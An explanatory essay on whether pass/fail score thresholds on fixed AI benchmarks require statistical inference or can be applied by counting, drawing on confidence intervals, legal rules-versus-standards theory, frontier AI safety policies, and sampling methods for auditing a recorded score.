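# Score thresholds on fixed benchmarks: when they need statistical inference and when they are deterministic rules

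## One test score and the five questions it can be used to answer

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with a method for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks mostly to compare models, but laws, company safety policies and contracts sometimes attach a consequence to a score. For example, a model that reaches a stated percentage may go on the market, or a supplier whose model misses it may not get paid. Someone, often an external auditor, then has to determine whether the model met the condition.

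An auditor can answer some questions about a test score by counting. For others, the score is only evidence about something nobody has fully observed, such as how the model would do on a second try or with customers. The auditor then needs statistical inference, which means reasoning from what the testers saw to what they didn't see, and stating how far off the answer might be. The two cases are easy to confuse because the same percentage can appear in both.

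### The terms

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its scoring rule. The rule is part of the item because a different rule can produce a different result. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, a public set of test results for AI agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the marking, but GPT-4o ranked first when an automatic grader did. A *fixed benchmark* is a closed, listed set of items that every tested model receives.

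A test score always describes a *configuration*: a model version, a system prompt (standing instructions given before any question), a set of tools, the sampling settings that control how random the model's word choices are, and a number of attempts at each item. These details can change the score a lot. On tau2-bench, another test of agents, Huang found that scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points when an agent got credit for succeeding at least once in four attempts rather than in a single attempt.

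A *run* is one pass of a configuration through all the items, and the *recorded score* is the score calculated from the runs the testers made and logged. A *threshold rule* attaches a consequence to whether a quantity is above or below a stated number. A *deterministic rule* is a threshold rule that uses the recorded score itself as that quantity, so a complete and correct record is enough to determine whether the consequence applies.

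The last term, *estimand*, comes from statistics and means the exact quantity that a decision is about. People should define it before they choose how to estimate it because, as *Causal clarity in statistical software* explains, the estimand guides both the design of a study and the choice of method. Everyday standards often leave it undefined. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming asked what it means when a blanket's label reads "50 per cent wool". It could mean that this blanket is half wool on average, or that a month's production is. If the half is measured by weight, at what humidity? Does the label hold if the bottom half of the blanket is wool and the top half is something else? No laboratory can test the claim until somebody specifies what the label means.

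### A model that got 181 out of 200

For example, a fixed benchmark might have 200 items and a rule that a model passes if it answers at least 90% of them (180) correctly. An auditor receives the log of one run, which shows 181 correct answers, a recorded score of 90.5%. The model would still pass with 180 correct answers but would fail with 179.

Someone with statistical training will probably want to put an error bar on that 90.5%. The usual method assumes that the benchmark's makers drew their 200 items at random from a very large pool of questions. Another draw would have produced a slightly easier or harder test, and the same model might have scored 88% or 93%. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of such scores, which is roughly the typical distance between one score and their average.

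Nobody has to draw the other tests to estimate it. For items that are simply right or wrong, the formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. Here that gives:

√(0.905 × 0.095 / 200) ≈ 0.0207

The standard error is therefore about 2.1 percentage points, or four items. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so with 800 items and the same score it would be half as large.

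A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. For a 95% interval, the evaluator adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, because a bell-shaped normal curve has 95% of its area within that distance of its centre. This gives 90.5% plus or minus 4.1 points, or about 86.4% to 94.6%. The 90% threshold is well inside this range.

The "95%" means that if many evaluators each drew 200 fresh items and did the same calculation, about 95% of their ranges would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool. It does not mean that this particular range has a 95% chance of containing that accuracy, though people often read it that way, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

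Their main complaint is about the simple formula itself, which goes wrong on small benchmarks and near the ends of the scale. A model with 200 correct answers out of 200 would get a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy on every other question were certain to be perfect. In simulated tests of 100 items, intervals that should have covered the true value 95% of the time covered it only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which came close to its promised coverage even on small tests. Its formula, with z = 1.96, is:

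(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 181 out of 200, this gives 85.6% to 93.8%, a little lower than the simple version. Both ranges include 90%, so the choice of formula makes no important difference in this example.

The pool matters more. Miller openly calls it "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Both intervals are ranges for the model's accuracy on that pool. Answering a different question about the model would require a different calculation, or perhaps none.

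### Five things the rule might be about

"The model must score at least 90%" could refer to any of these:

1. The *recorded score*: whether this configuration, in the run on the log, got at least 180 of the 200 items right. Only a mistake in the record could move this away from 90.5%. If the grader gave credit for two answers that the scoring rule counts as wrong, for instance, the correct total is 179.
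2. *Benchmark accuracy*: the configuration's expected score on the same 200 items over repeated runs, meaning the average that its scores would settle towards if the testers ran it again and again. It could differ from 90.5% because the one run on the log was a lucky one.
3. *Generalized accuracy*, a term which, like the one before it, comes from NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by the US standards institute: the configuration's expected score over a wider population of items like those in the benchmark. Here the luck could lie in the items, if these 200 happen to be easier than the rest.
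4. A *latent capability*: an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody observes directly and that evaluators infer from performance on items. If the model met some of the items during training, it could answer them from memory and look more able than it is.
5. *Deployment performance*: how the system does on the tasks, users and conditions it meets in use. It might do worse there simply because real users put their questions less clearly than the authors of the benchmark did.

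The answers to the last two questions need not be percentages. "90.5% of mathematical reasoning" has no meaning until someone builds a scale for mathematical reasoning, and a company may care more about one expensive failure in deployment than about the share of tasks that go well.

How much the second differs from the first varies a lot from test to test. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, repeats the whole suite five times for ten model set-ups. The average score had a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points from run to run, but in 49 of the 280 pairings of a set-up with a task, the result changed between pass and fail at least once. Scores varied much more on LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use that relies on an AI grader. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same set-up on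 it 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

Some of the chance variation in a score can come from the grader rather than the model under test. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI grader scored the same fixed answers twice, and the total moved by about one percentage point. On a 200-item benchmark, one point is two answers, enough to change a score from 181 to 179.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove chance from its choice of words, does not fully solve this either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an intergovernmental guide for outside evaluators, warns that answers still vary at that setting. One cause is the way providers' computers process requests in batches.

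Confusing the second target with the third leads to measurable errors. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each, then calculated each model's interval as if its 495 attempts were 495 separate problems. For a typical model, this interval was about half as wide as it should have been for accuracy on new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the expected score on the same 99. No single correction could fix both errors, because widening the interval to suit new problems would widen an interval that is already too wide for the same 99.

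### What decides whether inference is needed

Some writers on AI evaluation would say that the auditor with 181 correct answers always needs an interval. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, describes the result of scoring a fixed set of items as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, holds that the quantity of interest is the average over all possible questions, not the observed average. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) makes a similar argument from randomness. Because the same configuration can give different answers each time, a score is only a point estimate, a single best guess, of a random process. These works are mainly about comparing and understanding models, and people who do that usually want to know about more than the answers they observed.

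In an older statistical tradition, the answer depends on what the number is for. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, observed that the law requires a census to count the population as it stood on a certain date, and that the count must be complete for this purpose. They held that the same complete census "is only a sample" when it is used to generalize or to make decisions about the future.

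Deming later made this into a test. In what he called an enumerative study, people will act on the material being studied. For example, the number of seats a district gets in Congress depends on how many people live there, not on why they live there. In an analytic study, people will act on the process that produced the material, as when a farmer uses last year's trial to choose next year's wheat. Examining every unit completely answers an enumerative question, within the limits of the method of examination, but leaves an analytic question open no matter how many units there were.

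The thesis at issue is that whether a threshold rule needs statistical inference depends on what the rule is about, not on the benchmark's size or the presence of randomness. On this view, a rule about the recorded score needs no inference even if the benchmark has 20 items and the model's answers change from run to run, but a rule about deployment performance needs it even if the benchmark has 20,000 items and the model always gives the same answers.

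The thesis could be wrong in either direction. A rule might really be about the recorded score and still require the auditor to estimate something. Or a benchmark might be so large, or a model so repeatable, that counting is enough to answer a question about capability or deployment.

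## Rules about the recorded score

The argument that nobody needs statistics to apply a rule about the recorded score has three steps:

1. The rule makes a consequence depend on the recorded score.
2. An auditor with the complete log can see everything that goes into the recorded score.
3. So the auditor can find out by arithmetic whether the consequence applies.

In the 200-item example, the rule requires 180 correct answers and the log records 181, so the model passes. A confidence interval would add nothing, because the rule depends only on the recorded score, which is known.

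Anyone who thinks the auditor still has to estimate something must reject one of these steps. The second could fail if the log contains mistakes, and the third could fail if the rule doesn't specify the arithmetic. But most people uneasy about the argument would probably reject the first, saying that such a rule can't or shouldn't be about the score.

### A law about a meter reading

Police breath-test drivers because alcohol makes them dangerous, but some legislatures have tried to make the reading itself decisive. *The Right to Challenge the Accuracy of Breath Test Results* (Clark, 2013) describes how this went in Alaska.

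In Alaska, it is a crime to drive with at least 0.080 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. A 2008 state manual listed the testing machine's accuracy as plus or minus 0.005 grams, so a reading of 0.080 could come from a sample that contained 0.075. Alaska's courts once had to resolve this uncertainty in the driver's favour, but the legislature changed the law in 1996. Under the current text, in FindLaw's *Breath test result validity*, the result from a properly calibrated and approved machine "is not affected by the instrument's working tolerance". Delaware's wording is even stronger, and the reported figure there "shall be deemed to be the actual alcohol or drug concentration", whatever the test's margin of error.

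In 1999 Alaska's court of appeals held that a driver broke the law if the test result reached the limit. On this reading the result was an element of the crime, rather than evidence about the alcohol in the driver's body. Within three years the same court held instead that the result only created a presumption about the driver's alcohol level. The legislature amended the law again in 2004, but in 2013 Clark still found "considerable confusion" about what a prosecutor had to prove. So lawmakers can try to write a rule about a measurement, but the wording has to be very clear.

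A rule of this kind still allows some challenges to the measurement. In *State v. Rucker* (1972), a Delaware court held that a defendant could present evidence that someone had given the test badly, but could not rely on the general fact that approved tests vary even when people conduct them properly. The equivalent for a benchmark would let a supplier argue that the grader marked item 57 wrongly, but not that the model would probably have done better on another day.

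Clark argues that such laws violate the constitutional right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, because convicting someone on a single reading within the margin of error makes guilt depend on "a purely fortuitous result". One driver in Nevada blew into a machine twice and got 0.073 and then 0.083, on either side of the limit. This is a strong argument against jailing people under such a rule, but it doesn't show that anyone needs statistics to apply the rule. Clark's complaint is that applying it is too easy, since the court looks at a number and convicts.

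A higher law sometimes prevents rule-makers from making a score decisive. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hall v. Florida* (2014), Freddie Lee Hall was on death row and had an IQ score of 71. Florida's courts would not consider other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below. But the US Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, which is a condition and not a test score. Psychologists also read an IQ score as a range, for example five points on either side. A majority of the justices held that someone whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence.

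Florida's cutoff was deterministic, but Florida had no authority to replace the condition with the score. Similarly, if a statute bans the sale of dangerous models, a company can't comply by writing a policy that defines "dangerous" as a score above 90%. Two companies that sign a contract with each other usually have more freedom, and can make payment depend on the score itself, such as 180 correct answers.

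### The score could have been different

A statistician might object that the log is only a sample, as Deming and Stephan said of the census. Deming (1941), in *Statistical inference*, applied the same idea to factories, where a whole month's production is only a sample of what the same machines would make if they ran again. Likewise, the configuration that gave 181 correct answers might give 178 if it ran again.

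All of this is true and makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, but the rule depends only on the recorded score. Deming was writing here about people who want to know what the machines will do next. He later separated enumerative from analytic studies, and gave finding a fair price for an inventory as an example of an enumerative study. If a buyer agrees to pay $5 for each box in a warehouse, the bill depends only on the number of boxes there, even though the factory could easily have made a few more or fewer. Similarly, the votes cast settle an election, although a little rain might have changed the turnout.

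A supplier who relies on this reply can use the log to show only that the model met the condition in the contract, not that it is at least 90% accurate on questions of this kind. A supplier who wants to advertise the model's accuracy on such questions still needs statistical inference.

### Choosing 90% and checking 90%

Another objection is that the rule seems to be about how well a model works in practice, with the score as evidence. The parties presumably chose 90% because they expect models with such scores to work well.

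People need evidence to justify a threshold, but they don't need the same evidence to apply it. For example, a hospital group that wants to buy software for summarizing patient records might look at 40 systems that scored at least 90% on a benchmark and find that 34 of them (85%) worked well enough to keep. The 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from about 71% to 93%. The group should also check how systems with lower scores did, and whether next year's systems will resemble these 40. It may reasonably decide that 90% is a good threshold, or that the evidence is too weak. Once it has put 90% in a contract, though, this uncertainty doesn't affect whether a system that scored 181 out of 200 meets the threshold.

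Legal philosophers have a similar view of rules in general. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an "entrenched" generalization. The reason for a minimum driving age of 16 is that drivers should be responsible, but some 15-year-olds are responsible and some 17-year-olds are not. The age limit is a rule because officials follow it even when it is wrong about a particular teenager, whereas they would ignore a rule of thumb in such cases.

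Schauer also separates the power to revise a rule from the job of applying it. A police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles per hour may determine how fast a car was going, but not what speed should be unlawful. Similarly, an auditor who fails the model with 181 correct answers because of doubts that the benchmark predicts good summaries is rewriting the contract rather than applying it.

However, some rules do give this power to the person who applies them. Schauer thinks that American judges treat most legal rules as presumptions, which they follow unless they have a very good reason not to. A contract might similarly require a score of 90% "unless the score does not fairly reflect the model's ability". The auditor can then check the number by arithmetic but has to use inference to decide whether the exception applies. An exception elsewhere in the contract can change what the auditor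 has to find out, so it isn't enough to read only the sentence that contains the threshold.

### The cliff between 179 and 180

The most natural complaint about a threshold is that it's arbitrary. A model with 180 correct answers passes and a model with 179 fails, although the difference is half a percentage point and the standard error is about four items. A difference that small doesn't show that the first model is better.

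Any procedure that ends in "pass" or "fail" has a boundary somewhere. Suppose the parties try to be more careful and require the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to be at least 90%. With 188 of 200 answers correct, the lower end is 89.8%, and with 189 it is 90.4%. The new rule just raises the pass mark from 180 to 189, and one answer still separates a pass from a fail. The rule is also still deterministic, because the auditor can calculate the interval from the number of correct answers and the number of items.

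The alternative to a score threshold is to let someone judge each case. Lawyers call this a *standard*, as in "drive safely", and have long argued about when it works better than a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers decide in advance what is allowed or a judge or other official decides after people have acted. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for whoever judges them later. A rule makes more sense for a decision that comes up often, because lawmakers write it only once and it saves work each time it is applied.

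Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out in advance how it applies to them. With a numerical threshold, a developer who has the benchmark can run it, see 174 correct answers and keep working on the model, whereas a requirement to be "sufficiently accurate" leaves the developer guessing what the auditor will think. A numerical threshold also protects developers from differences between auditors, because two models with 179 correct answers will both fail, whoever checks the log.

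Schauer considers predictability a real but overstated benefit of rules, and puts more weight on avoiding mistakes. A rule will give some wrong answers, but officials who are allowed to depart from it whenever it seems wrong will also make mistakes, possibly more. If following the rule leads to six errors in a thousand cases and using judgement leads to ten, it would be odd to prefer judgement because one of the six errors was easy to see.

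The objection to rules is that they exclude things they should allow and allow things they should exclude. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and lets in a bear. Similarly, a threshold of 180 correct answers out of 200 would pass a model that makes 19 dangerous mistakes and fail one that makes 21 harmless ones. Better drafting can fix some of this. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. The contract could require 180 correct answers and no more than two mistakes on the 40 items about drug doses, and it would still be a deterministic rule.

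Most AI companies' policies on extreme risks lean towards standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Only two, xAI and Magic, put heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the science is young.

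The industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar position in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The paper describes a threshold that most of the companies share in some form, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise create biological threats. It recommends deciding this on the combined evidence of several evaluations, because a single one is unlikely to be enough. The Forum admits that "significant" leaves developers to use their own judgement and may make companies hard to compare.

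I think both sides are right, but about different decisions. Judgement is worth the effort when deciding whether a model could help someone make a weapon. For decisions that are more frequent and call for less effort, such as whether a model needs a closer look, a number may work better.

### METR's template

A policy can use both. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft with blanks for each company to fill in, meant for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A company that adopts it starts with cheap tests. If a model scores too high on them, stricter "Frontier Measures" take effect, including thorough testing for hazardous capabilities and any security and safety protections needed in light of the results.

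To avoid the stricter measures, a model must score below the listed threshold on every benchmark in two lists. The first list covers general ability and includes MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The second covers abilities that could be dangerous and includes ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. The company must also not have specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

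METR left the thresholds blank but supplied earlier results as a guide. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 85.7% on MMLU and 57.4% on ProtocolQA, where human experts scored 79%. A company might therefore choose thresholds of 80% on MMLU and 50% on ProtocolQA. If its model then scored 70% on MMLU and 51% on ProtocolQA, the stricter measures would take effect, because exceeding either threshold is enough to trigger them.

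METR concedes that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and its solution is to set the thresholds low. This illustrates the difference between justifying a threshold and applying it. Doubt about the benchmarks affects which threshold the company chooses, but once the threshold is set, the company can't dismiss a score of 51% by pointing out that ProtocolQA is an imperfect test.

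Setting low thresholds or using many benchmarks will produce false alarms. The template names eight benchmarks as examples. If a harmless model had an independent 5% chance of reaching each threshold, it would have a 34% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). Whoever fills in the blanks should consider this, but a false alarm mostly means some extra testing for the company, while a missed danger could be much worse.

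The steps after the alarm depend on inference and judgment instead of a deterministic rule. The company has to establish which dangerous tasks the model "robustly" cannot do, even after the kind of effort a malicious expert might make, and a committee and an outside organization make the final decision. Under the template, companies also forecast how much more computing power a model would need in training to exceed the thresholds, which requires inference because nobody has recorded those scores yet.

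Even with the blanks filled in, the first stage would not be quite deterministic. Some of the earlier results in the template are for a single attempt at each question. Others, including the ProtocolQA scores for AI models, are for "consensus@32", where the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts. The template allows companies to use such methods "where appropriate" but does not specify when that is.

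This choice can change the score substantially. If a test has two options per question and a model picks the right one 60% of the time on every question, its expected score is 60% with single attempts and about 87% with the consensus of 32 attempts, with ties broken at random. The same model could therefore fall below or above a company's 70% threshold, depending on which method the company uses.

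METR's template also has a small inconsistency about scores exactly at a threshold. Under one passage, the stricter measures take effect when a model reaches a threshold, but under another, the company must carry out its full evaluation for the first model that exceeds one. On a literal reading, a model that scores exactly at the threshold triggers the stricter measures but not the immediate evaluation that is their main purpose. The company might not have to do that evaluation until the next six-monthly round.

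### What the text of a rule has to fix

Gaps like these are a problem for the third step of the argument, the arithmetic, because an auditor can't do a calculation that the rule doesn't specify. The table below uses the 200-item benchmark and a contract that requires a model to "score 90%". In each row, the auditor has a complete and accurate record, but the verdict still depends on something the contract leaves out.

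| What the text leaves open | What the record shows | Reading that passes the model | Reading that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark | The publisher changed two answers in the key after the parties signed | Old key: 181 correct | New key: 179 correct |
| Configuration | The testers tried single attempts and a consensus of 32 | Consensus: 186 correct | Single attempts: 178 correct |
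| Which run counts | Three runs, with 181, 180 and 178 correct | Median: 180 | Average: 179.7 |
| Missing or unreadable answers | 179 correct, 19 wrong, 2 missing | Leave them out: 179/198 = 90.4% | Count them as wrong: 179/200 = 89.5% |
| Grader | A person and an AI grader marked the same answers | AI grader: 180 correct | Person: 178 correct |
| Rounding | 179.5 points, with half a point for one answer | To a whole percentage: 90% | No rounding: 89.75% |
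| Ties | Exactly 180 correct | "At least 90%" | "More than 90%" |

Statistics can't settle any of the cases in these rows. In the rounding example, everyone agrees that the model scored 179.5 out of 200, or 89.75%. Rounding to one decimal place gives 89.8%, which still fails, and rounding to a whole percentage gives 90%, which passes. The parties need to say which rounding rule they meant.

Leaving items out is more complicated because the effect depends on which items they are. Suppose a model gets 179 of the 200 right, and the parties later agree that two questions were faulty and remove them. With 198 items left, 90% is 178.2, so the model needs 179. If it got both faulty questions wrong, it still has 179 and passes. If it got both right, it drops to 177 and fails with 89.4%. The model would fail in both cases under a contract that required "180 correct answers", which is equivalent to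 "90%" only when the benchmark has 200 items.

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), another death penalty case before the U.S. Supreme Court, the prisoner had five IQ scores: 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78. Alabama suggested several ways to combine them, including the median (74), the average (74.6) and the highest score (78), but acknowledged that experts had no agreed method. The justices dismissed the case in May 2026 without settling how courts should weigh several scores. The people who write a benchmark contract can avoid this problem by stating in one sentence, before the first run, which run counts or how to combine the scores. If they wait until someone has seen the scores, whoever chooses between the median and the average will also be deciding whether the threshold is met.

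A server may crash during a test, or the model may give two answers to the same question. No list will cover every such problem, but a default can deal with the ones nobody thought of. Schauer calls such provisions closure rules and gives the example of officials who may impose a penalty only when their instructions plainly authorize it. For a benchmark, the parties could agree that an item counts as correct only if the log shows that the named grader marked it correct, and that the total is always out of 200. They might allow one retry after a technical failure, so that a supplier doesn't lose a contract because of a bad internet connection. If two answers are still missing after the retry, they count as wrong, and the model with 179 correct answers fails.

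## Checking that the recorded score is right

Even when a contract specifies the arithmetic exactly, its inputs could be wrong. In the 200-item example, the model got 181 and needed 180, so if two answers were wrongly credited, it should have failed. Margins this small do occur. The verdict on one Australian clinical benchmark, for example, depends on one or two answer keys.

An auditor can remove doubt about the recorded score by checking the whole record. But a full check can take a lot of work, and an auditor who checks only part of the record has to estimate how accurate the rest is, even though the threshold rule is deterministic.

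### What can be wrong with a record

The table lists what the auditor has to verify, with an example of a fault and the access needed to find it.

| What to verify | A possible fault | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The supplier tested a larger model than the one it delivers | Model files or version records, the full prompts and settings, and access to the delivered system |
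| Runs | The supplier ran the test ten times and reported the best result | Usage records covering every request to the model during the test period |
| Items and answer key | The testers used an old version of the benchmark | The official files and their fingerprints |
| Grading | A program misread some of the answers | For each item, the model's full answer, the part the program extracted and the mark |
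| Exclusions | The testers dropped three items after seeing the results | A dated list of excluded items, with reasons |

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) is an example of good record-keeping. Its records include exact versions, code, grading checks, file fingerprints and random seeds. A file's *fingerprint* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Random seeds are the starting numbers that let someone else repeat a program's random choices.

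The auditor needs each answer because serious grading faults can go unnoticed in a final percentage. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang describe the mistakes they found in their own testing software. One program, meant to extract a small model's answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong. While fixing another fault, the researchers introduced a new one, which they noticed only because they inspected the scorer's detailed output.

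The answer key can also be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong keys by comparing how 114 models answered about 21,000 items. Better models are normally more likely to get an item right, so the key is suspect if they are more likely than weaker models to be marked wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, according to a consensus of strong AI models. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmark makers had reused without correction.

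Whether an error in the answer key matters depends on the contract. If the contract counts answers that match the published key, a model still gets the point for matching a wrong entry, and the auditor should apply the key and report the error separately. If the contract requires answers that are actually correct, the auditor has to check the key as well as the grading. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used machine-learning benchmarks are wrong. That would be six or seven items out of 200, which could easily change a close verdict.

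Undisclosed runs are harder to detect because they don't appear in the log the supplier submits. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of reaching 180 on any one run. A supplier who secretly runs it ten times and submits the best result has a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and every mark in the log could be correct. The auditor needs records that the supplier didn't select, such as the computing provider's usage data. It may be simpler for the auditor to run the test.

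### How much access is enough

External evaluators often don't get this kind of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often have limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that is. A contract can avoid the problem by listing the logs the supplier must provide.

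*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system from outside and largely take the company's statements at face value, which would be too weak to verify a log that the company produced itself. At the second level, auditors see samples of the testing logs and records of how the company used its computers, repeat some of its evaluations, and compare statistical patterns in the models' behaviour to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to catch a company that reports only its favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels, which were not yet feasible in January 2026, add stronger protection against forged or altered logs.

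These audits cover whole companies, and the authors guess that one at the second level might cost a million dollars or more. Checking one score is a much smaller job. The current argument over "embedded" evaluators, who work inside AI companies, is also about much more than checking one score. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for employee-level access, partly because some of the worst risks may arise long before a company has a finished model to test. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised.

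An auditor can confirm that a model got 181 answers right without interviewing staff or studying how the company makes decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't generally make standardized safety claims that somebody could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor can verify the claim "this configuration got 181 of these 200 items right", but it is a much weaker claim than "this model is safe".

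### Re-grading some of the answers

A computer can re-mark 200 multiple-choice answers almost instantly, so the auditor should check all of them. But if the answers are summaries of patient records and a doctor has to read each one, the auditor may want to check only some.

For a model that passed, the mistakes that matter are among the 181 answers that got credit, because correcting a mistake among the other 19 could only raise the score. Lin and colleagues show how much the direction of errors can matter, using Kenyan wildlife records that landowners could use to earn payments for conservation. Mislabelling cattle as a lion can make a site look much more diverse, while confusing two common, similar species has little effect. The study site's diversity score fell from 8.16 to 4.94 after experts corrected the original labels.

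Suppose that exactly two of the 181 credited answers are wrong, which is just enough to reverse the verdict. The auditor picks *n* of the 181 at random and re-grades them. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance that the sample contains neither mistake is:

C(179, n) / C(181, n) = (181 − n)(180 − n) / (181 × 180)

If E of the N credited answers are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n of them contains no errors is C(N − E, n) / C(N, n). This formula comes from the *hypergeometric distribution*, which gives the chance of drawing a certain number of marked objects from a finite collection without putting any back.

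A sample of 140 answers has a 5.03% chance of missing both wrong answers, and a sample of 141 has a 4.79% chance. So the auditor has to re-grade 141 of the 181 answers and find no mistakes to confirm the pass at 95% confidence. If there were more than two wrong answers, a sample of this size would be even less likely to miss them all.

As with a confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure, not this particular verdict. If the model should have failed, the procedure would wrongly confirm the pass less than 5% of the time.

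This is an inference, but it needs much weaker assumptions than a confidence interval for the model's accuracy on unseen questions. The auditor has a list of all 181 answers and draws the sample with a random number generator, so it doesn't matter whether the mistakes are clustered in one topic or whether the model's answers are related to one another. The confidence interval treats the benchmark's 200 items as a random sample of all possible questions, but nobody drew them that way, and the pool of possible questions may not even be well defined.

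The finite list also makes the audit possible. An auditor who treated the 181 answers as a sample from an endless supply with the same error rate, 2 in 181, would need 270 error-free answers to reach 95% confidence, but only 181 exist. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) makes the same distinction for panels of AI judges. The hypergeometric formula is exact if the panel is a random sample from a fixed list of recorded votes, and a panel that includes every vote has no sampling error. If each judge is instead drawn from a population of possible judges, the votes follow the binomial distribution, and some uncertainty remains however many judges there are.

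### What can spoil the sample

The calculation is valid only if the supplier hands over the log, or at least its fingerprint, before learning which answers the auditor will check. Otherwise, the supplier could correct the marks in the sample and leave the rest unchanged.

The re-grading also has to be accurate. If the doctor overlooks one wrong answer in ten, the chance of finding neither of the two mistakes in a sample of 141 rises from 4.8% to about 8.9%. Even if the doctor read all 181 answers, the chance of overlooking both would be 1%.

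Checking the answers that look suspicious is a good way to find mistakes, and Land and Bikel's method can help to choose them, but finding no mistakes among them doesn't give a confidence level for the rest. An auditor can instead check the 40 most suspicious answers and then a random sample of the other 141. To keep the same guarantee, the sample must include 110 of those 141, which brings the total to 150 answers, only nine more than before.

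If the audit finds one mistake, the corrected score is 180, which still passes, but one more mistake would reverse the verdict. An auditor who planned from the start to allow for one mistake would need a sample of 177 answers. Starting with 141 and continuing to 177 only after finding a mistake raises the risk of wrongly confirming a pass, because the auditor could do so at either stage. If exactly two credited answers are wrong, this procedure confirms the pass about 8% of the time instead of less than 5%.

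For a test this small, the auditor should read the last four answers. On larger tests, the auditor can use *confidence sequences*, which are ranges that remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results and whenever the auditor decides to stop. Lin and colleagues use them to decide when an expert can stop checking records. A separate step chooses which records to check next by predicting where a correction would reveal the most about the final result. To estimate the error rate among 33,403 wildlife labels to within two percentage points, an earlier method of this kind typically needed 4,021 checks and theirs needed 603.

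### Larger margins and election audits

The number of answers that need checking falls quickly as the score rises above the pass mark. For each score, the table below gives the number of wrongly credited answers that would turn the pass into a fail, and the smallest error-free sample that rules out that many errors at 95% confidence.

| Credited answers | Mistakes needed to reverse the pass | Answers to re-grade |
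|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 171 |
| 181 | 2 | 141 |
| 182 | 3 | 115 |
| 183 | 4 | 96 |
| 185 | 6 | 72 |
| 190 | 11 | 45 |

A narrow fail is easier to check than a narrow pass when the pass mark is high. If a model got credit for 179 of 200 answers, only a mistake among the 21 answers marked wrong could make it pass, and the auditor can read all 21. With a pass mark of 100 out of 200, a narrow pass and a narrow fail would take about the same work to check.

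Sampling is also much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a program failed to read 56% of the answers, as happened to Li and colleagues, an auditor who checked ten random answers would almost certainly notice, because the chance that all ten were readable is less than 1 in 3,000. Two bad marks out of 181 are much harder to find, but they matter just as much when the score is near the threshold.

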